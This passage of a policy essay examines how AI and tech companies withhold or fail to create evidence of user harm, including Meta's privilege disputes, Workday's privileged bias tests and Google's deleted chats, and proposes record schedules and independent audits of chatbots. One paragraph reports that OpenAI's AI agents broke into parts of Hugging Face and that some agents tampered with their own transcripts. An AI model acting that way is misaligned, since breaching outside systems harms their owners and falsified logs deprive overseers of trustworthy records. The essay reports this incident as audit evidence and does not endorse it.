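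The business groups argue that lawyers routinely correct careless wording, such as one employee's guess presented as the company's conclusion. They say companies could not safely ask for legal help if any advice that made a case harder to prove counted as misconduct. This is a good argument for letting lawyers correct wording, but a poor one for letting them remove a finding or block a study. In July 2026, the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn Williams's orders. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), it held that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", which does not mean that it agreed with her.

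Kang's approach seems the best of the three because it protects the lawyer's advice and still shows what effect the advice had. It cannot help if lawyers stop a study before anyone writes a draft.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers took a stricter view of privilege during the states' trial against Meta. At a hearing on August 21, 2026, she said that a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which is not privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She still protected one exhibit that was entirely a lawyer's opinion. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook. Meta settled five days later. She approved the deal the same day, after a hearing where she raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta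 Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

### Google's deleted chats

By default, Google deleted one-to-one chats between employees after 24 hours, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. Employees could extend that to 30 days by turning on chat history. In a court filing, the Justice Department (2023) alleged that Google should have stopped the deletions in mid-2019, when it expected the government's antitrust suit. Google instead left employees to change the setting for each chat, and few did.

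JD Supra's *Antitrust Sanctions* notes that the practice dated from 2008, so Google did not invent it for this lawsuit. But some employees clearly understood its value. 404 Media's *Here’s 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* describes messages in which staff asked each other to turn history off before discussing sensitive subjects.

Three federal judges criticized Google, but only one penalized it. In the case over Google's app store, Judge James Donato let the jury presume that the lost chats would have hurt Google, according to Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. Edelman also quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitting that he had marked emails as privileged when he was not seeking legal advice. Judge Amit Mehta, in the search case, was "taken aback" by how far Google went to keep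 its discussions off the record, but neither he nor Judge Leonie Brinkema, in the advertising case, imposed a penalty. Edelman points out in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* that both had already found Google liable, so a presumption would have added nothing.

These were antitrust cases, and the chats may have had nothing to do with harm to users. But an AI lab with the same setting would lose conversations like the one OpenAI's Model Behavior team had on Slack about the HH update.

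### Workday's privileged tests

A company can also test its product thoroughly and withhold the results from anyone who sues. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and every employer rejected him. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he and other applicants allege that Workday's AI screening is more likely to turn down people who are African American, disabled or over 40. They asked for the data, code and results of Workday's own bias tests.

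In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over its bias tests because they were privileged. Maatman, Brown and Underwood give her reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were meant to inform legal advice rather than the business, and no regulator had received the results. Workday had told the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tested for bias, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside court did not waive the privilege. The district judge let her decision stand in June.

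In an earlier order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Judge Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also accepted Workday's statement that it had no data on the race, age or disability of the people in its evaluation data. That ended the plaintiffs' request for that data, because a company can't be forced to hand over information it never collected.

Defence lawyers have taken note of the 2026 ruling. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from the law firm Houston Harbaugh, calls it a roadmap and advises companies to have lawyers choose the data and define the method from the first day. Maatman and colleagues give similar advice.

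This approach can also hurt the company. Workday limited the results to people who needed them to give legal advice, so an engineer who could have corrected a biased model might never have seen them. A company also can't use a good result in its defence while keeping it secret, and Houston Harbaugh warns that it may have to disclose the underlying data if it uses the result in court to argue that its tool is fair.

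Beeler's ruling doesn't protect tests that a company runs for ordinary business reasons. In a suit over gambling with Roblox's virtual currency, a court ordered Roblox to produce most of its documents about outside organizations that had evaluated its safety for children, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

### Why not knowing is a poor defence

Ignorance of a product's harms helps a company most against claims of deception and demands for punitive damages, which usually depend on what the company knew, but much less against negligence claims. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must know its product as an expert would and test it as thoroughly as the danger warrants.

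Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court did this with a defendant who believed a fact was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If Meta dropped questions about psychological harm because the answers were risky to have, a plaintiff could argue that Meta was also deliberately ignorant.

The duty to test has limits, though. Many states do not recognize failure to test as a separate claim, so a plaintiff still has to show that the product was defective or lacked a warning, and that a proper test would have revealed the danger. Chatbot companies also dispute that their services are products.

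Good records can also clear a company. Meta was able to keep its lawyers' advice secret in the federal case because old drafts had survived. Or suppose an engineer warns that a chatbot's memory feature is making users suicidal, and the company then tests the feature on 300,000 people in each group and finds no increase. The test is a strong answer to the warning, but the jury will see only the warning if the company has deleted the test.

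### What the law requires companies to keep

US law is much clearer about preserving evidence than about creating it. Litigation holds and Rule 37(e) cover only records that somebody made, so they don't require a lab to run a test or write down a decision.

Newer laws require some records in advance. The table shows the main ones and whether they cover harm to an individual user.

| Law | What companies must keep or report | Harm to one user |
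|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation and test results; for the most capable models, also serious incidents | Partly, since incidents include a death or serious harm to health |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs for at least six months and documentation for ten years | Yes, but most chatbots are not high-risk |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly risk assessments by the largest platforms, with supporting documents for three years | Only as part of a wider risk, for example to minors or mental well-being |
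| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, with unredacted copies for five years, and reports of critical safety incidents | Almost never |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | Almost never |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | Yearly counts of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 | Yes |

The EU's code of practice gives detailed rules for general-purpose models, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to keep their documentation for ten years after a model's release and their incident records for five. They also agree to record key decisions about large-scale risks and to report a death within ten days. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could qualify if the model directly or indirectly led to it, though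 the developer is the first to judge whether it did. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

The act's stricter rules for high-risk systems would cover a hiring tool like Workday's but not an ordinary companion chatbot, and they do not yet apply.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern catastrophes. SB 53 covers incidents such as the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model, if they injure or kill someone. If a chatbot encouraged one teenager's suicide, neither law would require its developer to report it. The RAISE Act once had an excellent rule on records. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as a model was in use plus five years. Later amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53. A similar rule would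 be just as useful for tests of whether a chatbot flatters users or how it responds to a suicidal user.

SB 243 is the only American law in the table that is mainly about ordinary users, but the number of crisis referrals, which it requires companies to report, is a poor measure. A chatbot that fails to detect a crisis makes no referral, so the companies with the worst products could report the lowest numbers.

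### A schedule of records

None of these laws would require a chatbot company to keep everything a court needs to decide whether its product hurt someone. The proposed schedule below is based on the evidence that plaintiffs, regulators and researchers have wanted and often failed to get.

| Record | Purpose | Keep for | Privacy safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions, with the software to run them | Rerunning a harmful conversation, or testing a safeguard that the company rejected | 10 years after withdrawal | Run old models only on secure machines, since they may repeat personal data from training |
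| System prompts, filters and memory settings, with dates | Recreating the product that a user had | 10 years after withdrawal | Store no users' data with them |
| A/B tests, including unfinished ones | Showing what one feature did, and whether the company picked its best results | 10 years | Keep the totals and delete individual records after 2 years |
| Launch decisions and dissents | Showing what staff warned of, who decided and why | 10 years | Remove junior employees' names before any publication |
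| Drafts of research on users | Showing what lawyers or managers changed | 10 years | Remove participants' names from the first draft on |
| Safety flags | Counting crises before and after an update | 10 years for counts, 2 for the flagged text | Store the counts without account names |
| Sampled logs | Finding harms that the software missed | 2 years | Encrypt them, and have an outside board approve each use |
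| Transcripts of staff working with AI agents | Showing what staff asked for, and what the agents found | 2 years, or 10 if they fed into a study or launch | Remove users' data before an agent sees it |

A ten-year retention period matches the EU code and suits American injury law. In California, people usually have two years to sue over an injury, but for a child those two years don't start until they turn 18. Someone hurt at 13 could therefore sue just before turning 20, nearly seven years later.

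Every reviewer should record a view on each launch, even if it is only "no objection". A jury could then see whether a reviewer who gave a warning had objected to two of the last 50 launches or to 40 of them. Staff may write less candidly if they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read their comments. A short form that asks only what the risk is, what the evidence is and which test would settle the question could help. The person who approves the launch would have to answer each objection in writing.

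For the sample of logs, labs should follow about 300,000 randomly chosen users for each major version, roughly the number needed to detect a rise in signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.18%. That is only about one in 2,700 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025. By contrast, the court order in the *New York Times* case made OpenAI keep every chat it would otherwise have deleted.

If a user deletes a chat, the company should delete the text but keep a record of the date, the model version and any flags, without the account name. Otherwise the counts would leave out the conversations teenagers most want to hide. If a user, a family or a regulator reports serious harm, the company should immediately preserve all the data in the user's account, even if it hasn't decided whether it expects a lawsuit.

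This schedule puts users' privacy at risk, because hackers would want the sample and police might subpoena it. The two-year limit reduces that risk, but the company may no longer have the text when a family comes forward after five years. That loss seems acceptable, since families can often recover the chats from the user's own phone or account, and storing the sample for a decade would keep the most private conversations of 300,000 people on file.

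### Staff conversations with AI agents

Staff at AI companies now do much of their coding and analysis with AI agents, and the transcripts record that work in more detail than most emails do. Suppose the data scientist with the ten slides had asked an agent to analyze her A/B test, and the agent had reported that the warmer version set off more self-harm flags. If she had told it to leave that out, the slides would look harmless, and only the transcript would show that she knew about the flags.

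Such transcripts are probably not privileged in most cases. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, were not protected. His two main reasons were that the conversations were not confidential and that no lawyer had directed the defendant to have them (O'Melveny, 2026). The defendant later sent the material to his lawyers, but that did not make it privileged, according to *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026).

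This is one trial judge's ruling about a consumer account. A court might rule differently if a company's lawyers direct the work and it is done on a business account with confidentiality terms. But an engineer who asks an agent to analyze a launch test isn't seeking legal advice, so her transcript is an ordinary business record.

Cox and Dabdoub also describe a December 2025 ruling in a copyright suit against Anthropic. The court held that a party that presents its tests of an AI system as evidence must also hand over the unsuccessful attempts. The court wrote that whoever supplies the numerator must let the other side discover "the denominator". If an AI company told a jury that its chatbot had responded safely in all 40 of its test conversations, the parents could ask how many others it had run. A company that had run 400 and kept only those 40 would have no records to show how the chatbot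 responded in the other 360.

### Three remedies for the incentive problem

The first remedy is the adverse inference, which lets a jury presume that missing records would have hurt the company. In the memory feature example, suppose the inference raised the cost of not checking a harmful feature from $100 million to $150 million. The average cost of not checking would rise to $30 million, more than the $24 million cost of the study, so the company would run it. But under Rule 37(e) the plaintiff must prove that the company meant to deprive her of the records. If judges allowed the inference in only one case in five, the average cost would be $22 million, and the company would still skip the study.

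Legislators could strengthen this remedy by listing the records that companies must keep and letting juries draw the inference whenever a listed record is missing without a good reason. That would make deletion riskier but would do little about studies that companies never started, unless the law also required those studies.

Limited protection for good-faith research makes it less legally risky for labs to investigate the harms of their products. Two older American policies offer models. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send analyses of their errors to safety organizations in confidence, but patients' medical records stay open to discovery. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find violations through their own audits, report them promptly and correct them.

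A law could stop plaintiffs from using an AI company's study to seek punitive damages if the company had registered the study in advance, published the results within a year and acted on them. Plaintiffs could still use the study as evidence that the product caused harm. In the example, if this cut what injured users could win from $80 million to $50 million, checking would cost the company $18 million on average, less than the $20 million for not checking. Injured users would receive less money, which is hard to justify unless the law leads to studies that companies would not otherwise run. Full privilege, as in Workday's case, also encourages testing, but it gives the company no reason to publish the results or fix the product.

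The third remedy is to make studies of harm mandatory, so the company no longer decides whether to run them. US regulators require drug makers to run trials before they sell a drug and can order more studies afterwards. A similar rule for chatbots would impose the same cost on every competitor, so no company would be at a disadvantage for being the only one to look for harm. But a company could satisfy the rule with a study that finds nothing because it enrolls too few people or leaves out questions about psychological harm. To prevent this, the regulator would have to set the outcomes to measure, the number of users and the length of the study.

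A requirement to run studies would also have to exempt small companies. A company with 50,000 users could not detect the rise from 0.15% to 0.18% even if it enrolled all of them. Mandatory studies are probably the best of the three remedies for the handful of chatbots with hundreds of millions of users. The limited protection would suit smaller companies that choose to do research anyway.

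## How audits could use what discovery teaches

If a regulator orders a chatbot company to study its product's effects, someone independent has to check that the company asked the right questions and reported all the answers. An auditor could do this using the kinds of internal records that plaintiffs have had to sue for. Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states will be an early test, because it gives an outside auditor access to the company's data, documents and staff.

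### The auditor at Meta

Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered the settlement as a consent judgment, which a court can enforce like any other order. Meta has six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General says that, for five years, the auditor will evaluate whether Meta has made the changes and whether they work.

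Section III of the judgment sets out the auditor's powers. Meta pays the auditor, but a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree to the choice. Bansal and Hendrix report that the auditor can see raw data, internal documents and communications, and can question staff, as far as needed to evaluate the changes. Meta may not retaliate against employees who talk to the auditor. It may redact privileged material but must give its basis in writing. The judgment also sets a five-year retention period for records.

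The auditor can take concerns straight to the states' committee. If the auditor identifies a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. The full reports are confidential, but the public gets summaries.

An important advantage of this access over discovery is that an auditor can look at the data directly, while a plaintiff's lawyer has to describe a document before the company will search for it. At the states' trial, former Instagram data scientist George Volichenko testified about an optional feature that prompted teenagers to take a ten-minute break after a lot of scrolling. Only 0.165% of them had turned it on, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. The public learned this nearly three years after the states sued, but an auditor with the raw data could probably have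 found it in an afternoon.

But the auditor can only check what the settlement covers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that the agreement leaves the algorithmic feed largely untouched. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the advertising business that rewards Meta for holding teenagers' attention, and EPIC makes one about Meta's use of personal data. If these critics are right, Instagram could still harm its users even if Meta complied fully with the settlement.

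Some of the terms are also easy to meet without helping anyone. Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An automatic thank-you message might count as a response. To find out whether reporting helps, the auditor would have to read a random sample of the reports and ask the teenagers what happened next.

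Arturo Béjar, who testified for the states, wants Meta to have "effectiveness obligations", with somebody independent measuring the harm young people experience. His objection is a good one, but the judgment may partly meet it, because the auditor's job includes assessing whether the changes work. Much will depend on whether the auditor runs its own surveys or relies on Meta's.

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomes independent checks on Meta's statements but objects that parents won't see the data and so can't judge the platform's safety for themselves. The retention period is also a little short, because someone hurt at 13 may have nearly seven years to sue in California, and by then Meta could have deleted some of the records.

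Even so, Swift (2026) reported in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* that Meta whistleblowers and others regard the auditor as a key part of the deal. New Mexico, which won in court instead of settling, did not get an auditor.

### The research foundation

Meta also agreed to the creation of an independent foundation to study how social media affects well-being. Meta will share data with the foundation, but only from users who consent. Platformer welcomed the idea, noting that Meta had drastically cut its internal research and data sharing after Frances Haugen's leak, but questioned how much freedom the researchers would have.

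Asking for consent is the right way to treat people's personal data, but it can badly distort the results. Teenagers who have died can't consent, and compulsive users may be less likely to. Suppose that 20,000 of a million teenagers use Instagram compulsively, and that 5% of them consent, compared with 20% of the others. The foundation would get data on 1,000 compulsive users and 196,000 others. Compulsive use would appear to affect 0.5% of teenagers, when the true figure is 2%.

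The auditor could help correct this because it can see data on all users. It could tell the foundation how those who consented differ from the rest in age, hours of use and late-night use. The researchers could then give more weight to the kinds of users who rarely consented. Sharing these differences would not reveal anyone's identity, but the judgment's confidentiality terms might need to allow it.

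If the foundation receives only data, its work will also be observational. To find out whether endless scrolling harms teenagers, it would need Meta to turn the feature off for some randomly chosen volunteers, as outside academics did with whole accounts in 2020.

### Three kinds of access

Most auditors of AI companies have had much less access than Meta's auditor will have. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and products anyone can use. Developers that allow more access usually do so under one-off contracts, which let them influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

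The argument that this is not enough goes back at least to *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. The table applies the paper's three kinds of access to the harms that chatbots may do to their users.

| What auditors can reach | What they can learn | What they still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the current chatbot replies to test messages | Older and rejected versions, real users and the company's reasons |
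| The model's internals | How the reply changes if they alter the model itself, and which version wrote an old reply | What the company knew, and how users fared |
| The company's records | Experiments, warnings, launch decisions and patterns of use | Anything staff never recorded, and what happened after a user left |

Access to a model's internals matters less for these harms than for hidden dangers such as deception by the model, but it is still useful. An auditor could alter a commercial chatbot's internals to make it warmer, as Kirk and colleagues did with an open model, and test whether it then agrees with delusions more often. However, access to the model would not reveal that an employee had warned against launching it.

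Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to one system. At the second, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third level nor the fourth is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, fairly soon, for the leading companies.

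Auditors at these higher levels would test models, see governance records and interview staff. The paper's scope includes addiction to AI and help with self-harm, which many safety audits leave out. Several of its authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from more auditing. But an audit at the second level would probably reveal most of what plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases want to know. A launch review is an ordinary document that an auditor can read without any new technology.

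AI companies have made narrower proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that frontier developers should engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. Such a review could expose a weak argument in a report, but it might not reveal that the company left out a test. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs. An evaluator inside a lab could hear an objection on the day someone raises it, years before a lawyer could. The danger is that evaluators who work alongside the staff will adopt their assumptions.

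Proposals differ on who should employ the auditors. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors, with a separate body to supervise them and rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. They also favor looking for ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company being audited. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) doubts that it is worth building a new private industry for only about five frontier labs, and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent. That seems right for the few largest chatbots, but there are far more companion apps, and a government team would struggle to cover them all.

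An investigation at OpenAI shows how much auditors can learn from company records, and how hard those records are to examine. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, METR spent six days examining what they had done. It found that the agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack. Testing the finished model could not have shown this. But METR had to rely heavily on AI to read the records, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the main authors, half-jokingly called the effort a "slop-vestigation". Some agents had also found ways to tamper with their own transcripts, so an auditor can't assume that a log is accurate just because no person edited it.

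### An audit of a companion chatbot

Discovery is a good guide to what an audit should ask for. The Knight-Georgetown Institute divides the material that plaintiffs request from technology companies into two groups. Upstream discovery covers the company's own conduct, such as its design choices, tests and research on harm. Downstream discovery covers what users do and what happens to them, including signs that they have become dependent on the product.

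Lawsuits often produce one without the other. In the social media litigation, the two sides could not agree on which user data the companies had to preserve. The court gave up on a comprehensive order and instead adopted a form for preserving the plaintiffs' own accounts. Those accounts may be enough to tell one teenager's story, but they can't show whether a feature harmed users in general. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a discrimination suit against an insurer, State Farm tried to keep statistics about its customers out of the first phase of discovery.

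An audit can request both kinds of material together. Suppose the hypothetical chatbot company, which launched the warmer version of its assistant despite the extra self-harm flags, settles with the states and accepts an auditor on terms like Meta's. The auditor first lists its questions and the records needed to answer them.

| Question | Upstream records | Downstream records |
|---|---|---|
| Does the warm version cause more crises than the cool one? | Plans and results of every test that compared them | Flags, hours of use and sampled chats for users of each version |
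| Do users get the safeguards that the company advertises? | Design documents and the reason for each default setting | The share of users in each age group who have each safeguard on |
| What did managers know when they launched? | Launch reviews, staff objections and the reports sent to managers | The counts of flagged users available on that date |
| Could the company have launched something safer? | Rejected versions and estimates of their cost | How users of those versions fared in tests |

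The cost estimates in the last row could be especially revealing. The states presented evidence that Meta expected hiding "like" counts to reduce its advertising revenue by 1%, and alleged that the company then declined to hide them by default. When auditors can compare a cost like this with a measured effect on users, the public can judge whether the company made a reasonable choice.

Auditors also have to define their terms before they see any results. In the lawsuits the Knight-Georgetown Institute surveyed, the two sides fought over the meaning of "location information", "algorithmic tool" and "recommendation", because a narrow definition let the company hand over less. Chatbot auditors should state what counts as a crisis, a companion feature and a safety test, and learn the company's internal names for them.

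#### Checking that the records are complete

A company could give the auditors 45 reassuring experiments and leave out five alarming ones. To guard against this, the auditors should pick 30 past changes at random from the software that controls which users see which version of the product, rather than from the company's list, and ask for the test results and launch review behind each. If the company had withheld the records for 10% of its changes, the sample would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of them. The company would have to explain any missing record, though the explanation might be innocent.

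Auditors may also need records from a second company. Many companion apps run on a model that another company developed, so the app's maker may hold the conversations while the developer holds the model and its safety tests. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the applicants wanted data from twelve of Workday's customers, and Workday argued that it did not own the data or have legal access to it. A chatbot audit would avoid that dispute if the contract between the two companies gave auditors access to the records each one holds.

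#### Sampling users and asking them questions

The auditors next draw a sample of users and read several months of each person's chats on secure machines. A simple random sample would contain too few of the heavy users, who matter most. Suppose 3% of users talk to the chatbot for hours a day, and 4% of these heavy users have had a crisis, compared with 0.2% of the others. A simple random sample of 2,000 people would include about 60 heavy users, two or three of whom would have had a crisis. If the auditors instead chose 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 others, about 40 of the heavy users would have had a crisis, enough to study what went wrong.

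Simply counting the crises in this sample would exaggerate the problem, so the auditors weight each group by its real share of users. The overall rate is 0.03 × 4% + 0.97 × 0.2%, or about 0.31%. The estimate for ordinary users would still be rough, because only about two crises are expected among the 1,000 in the sample.

Chats don't show how people fared afterwards, so the auditors should also survey users of each version about their sleep, friendships and mood. The company shouldn't be able to remove questions, as Jason Sattizahn says Meta did with questions about psychological harm. People in crisis may be the least likely to answer, so the auditors should check whether users of the warm version reply less often than users of the cool one. If they do, the survey could make the warm version look safer than it is.

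Unlike lawyers, auditors can also start work before a launch. They can ask the company to give a new version to a randomly chosen half of its users a month early. The test would only expose users to a product the company already planned to release, and with about 287,000 people in each group, it could detect the modest rise in suicidal planning calculated earlier. The auditors should agree in advance on how large a rise in crises would halt the launch. A month is too short to reveal harm that builds up over a year, so the company would need to keep a smaller group on the old version for longer.

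#### Rerunning old models

The auditors can use the old versions of the model to rerun the worst conversations and test whether the cool version or a rejected safeguard would have changed the reply. But they first need to check that the company has given them the right version. A chatbot writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word (or part of a word) and then choosing one. With access to the model's internals, the auditors can calculate the probability that the stored version assigns to each word in an old reply. If that version wrote the logged replies, these probabilities should be about the same, on average, as those for the words in new replies it writes to the same messages. They will usually be lower if another version wrote the logged replies.

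Auditors can tell little from one reply, but several thousand should show a clear difference between even similar versions. They also need the original system prompt and settings for this test, since a missing prompt could make the same model look like a different one. They can't run the test through the public interface unless the company also discloses the probabilities, which most users never see.

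#### Interviewing staff

The auditors should use the documents, not a list from managers, to choose whom to interview. They should also interview some staff picked at random. If they talk to 40 of the 120 people who worked on the chatbot, a manager can't easily tell which of the 40 raised a concern. This protects employees better than a ban on retaliation alone, since an employer can usually find another reason to fire someone.

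Interviews can explain numbers that would otherwise look like simple failures. Volichenko testified that when he asked about the low use of safety features, his manager told him not to worry because his team existed "partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits", a reason that adoption figures could not have shown. But employees interviewed in an audit are usually not under oath, and the company's lawyers can't cross-examine them. Before relying on an account like Volichenko's, an auditor should ask for the manager's account and look for messages from the same week.

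#### Publishing the results

Before the report is final, the company should have a chance to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. That would address the common complaint about selective quotation, because the company could point to a follow-up study or the rest of an email chain. The company should not be able to change the conclusions, but the report can include its reply if it still disagrees.

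The public version should give the rate of crises for each version and age group, the number of experiments the auditors checked, and the safeguards the company rejected, with its stated reasons. It should also disclose how much the auditors had to take on trust. The conversations, employees' names and exact thresholds for safety flags should stay private. A regulator should get the full report, except for users' identities.

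The audit report should also state when it stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's findings should expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A chatbot can change within weeks, so a company shouldn't cite a favorable report on the warm version in an advertisement after adding a memory feature the auditors never examined.

### Whether audit reports should stay confidential

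A frank audit may become evidence in a later lawsuit against whoever commissioned it. In *Soucek v. Roblox*, a suit over gambling with Roblox's virtual currency, the plaintiffs asked for documents about Roblox's use of outside organizations to evaluate its safety and suitability for children and teenagers. Roblox objected that the plaintiffs should get this material from the other organizations that held it. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the court ordered Roblox to produce it anyway, including documents about organizations named in Roblox's own safety guides. The court exempted documents solely about certain other dangers, such as grooming, terrorism and bullying.

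The ruling seems fair, because Roblox had used these organizations' names to reassure parents and the exemptions kept the request close to the subject of the lawsuit. But companies that read the ruling may decide to commission fewer evaluations, or to have their lawyers run them so that they are privileged, as Workday did with its bias tests.

The plaintiffs in the federal litigation against Meta have already asked the company for the government subpoenas it received about children's safety and its responses to them. The families and school districts still suing Meta will probably request its audit reports too. A promise to keep a report confidential doesn't make it privileged, so a judge could order Meta to hand the reports over under a protective order, which would help those plaintiffs but not the public.

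The case for confidentiality is that people are franker when they don't expect their words to become public. An engineer might admit to an auditor that a safeguard fails one time in five, and the auditor might write "this feature is dangerous" instead of something vaguer. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and security testers under strict terms. Secrecy may also help users directly, since a company can fix a weakness before anyone learns to exploit it.

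The objection is that the public bears the risk. Under the Meta judgment, the auditor could report that a safeguard doesn't work, Meta could adopt a weak plan to fix it, and parents might see only a mild summary. Other companies would not learn from the failure either. The states' committee is supposed to prevent this, but its members have many other cases and can't pressure Meta by publishing the full report.

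US courts have been skeptical of the argument that companies will be less open with their financial auditors if the auditors' papers can be disclosed. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), an accounting firm made this argument to keep its working papers from the tax authorities. The Supreme Court rejected it, reasoning that an auditor owes a duty to the public and that a company that holds back information risks losing the favorable opinion it needs. That risk matters to companies because investors expect an audit of their accounts. A chatbot company can sell its product without an audit, so the threat of an unfavorable opinion is much weaker.

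More candor also does not necessarily make users safer. Suppose a chatbot has ten serious faults. A confidential audit finds eight, and the company fixes four. A public audit finds only six because staff are more guarded, but the publicity leads the company to fix five. The public audit is better for users even though it finds fewer faults. If fear of publicity made staff so guarded that the public audit found only three, the confidential audit would be better. Nobody seems to have measured which case is more realistic for AI companies.

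Some audit designs give up less of either benefit. The simplest is to make audits compulsory, so that a company can't avoid embarrassment by declining to have one. A company would also find it harder to claim privilege over a compulsory audit that goes to a regulator, since Workday could withhold its tests partly because no regulator had received them. Employees might still be guarded in interviews, but the auditors could check what they said against the records.

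An audit law could also leave the measured rates, the tests and the company's original records open to discovery but protect the auditors' recommendations and interview notes, as US law already protects hospitals' analyses of their errors. Companies would try to put inconvenient facts in the protected part of the audit, so the auditors should decide where each finding goes.

A third possibility is to delay publication. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they reveal it. Chatbot auditors could do the same, then publish their findings whether or not the company had acted. This would give companies a reason to fix flaws quickly and still let parents and other companies learn what went wrong.

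These designs can be combined. A compulsory audit with findings made public after 90 days would probably serve users better than Meta's arrangement. But the delay would be indefensible if auditors found that a chatbot was encouraging suicidal teenagers to kill themselves, so auditors would need the power to warn the public immediately.
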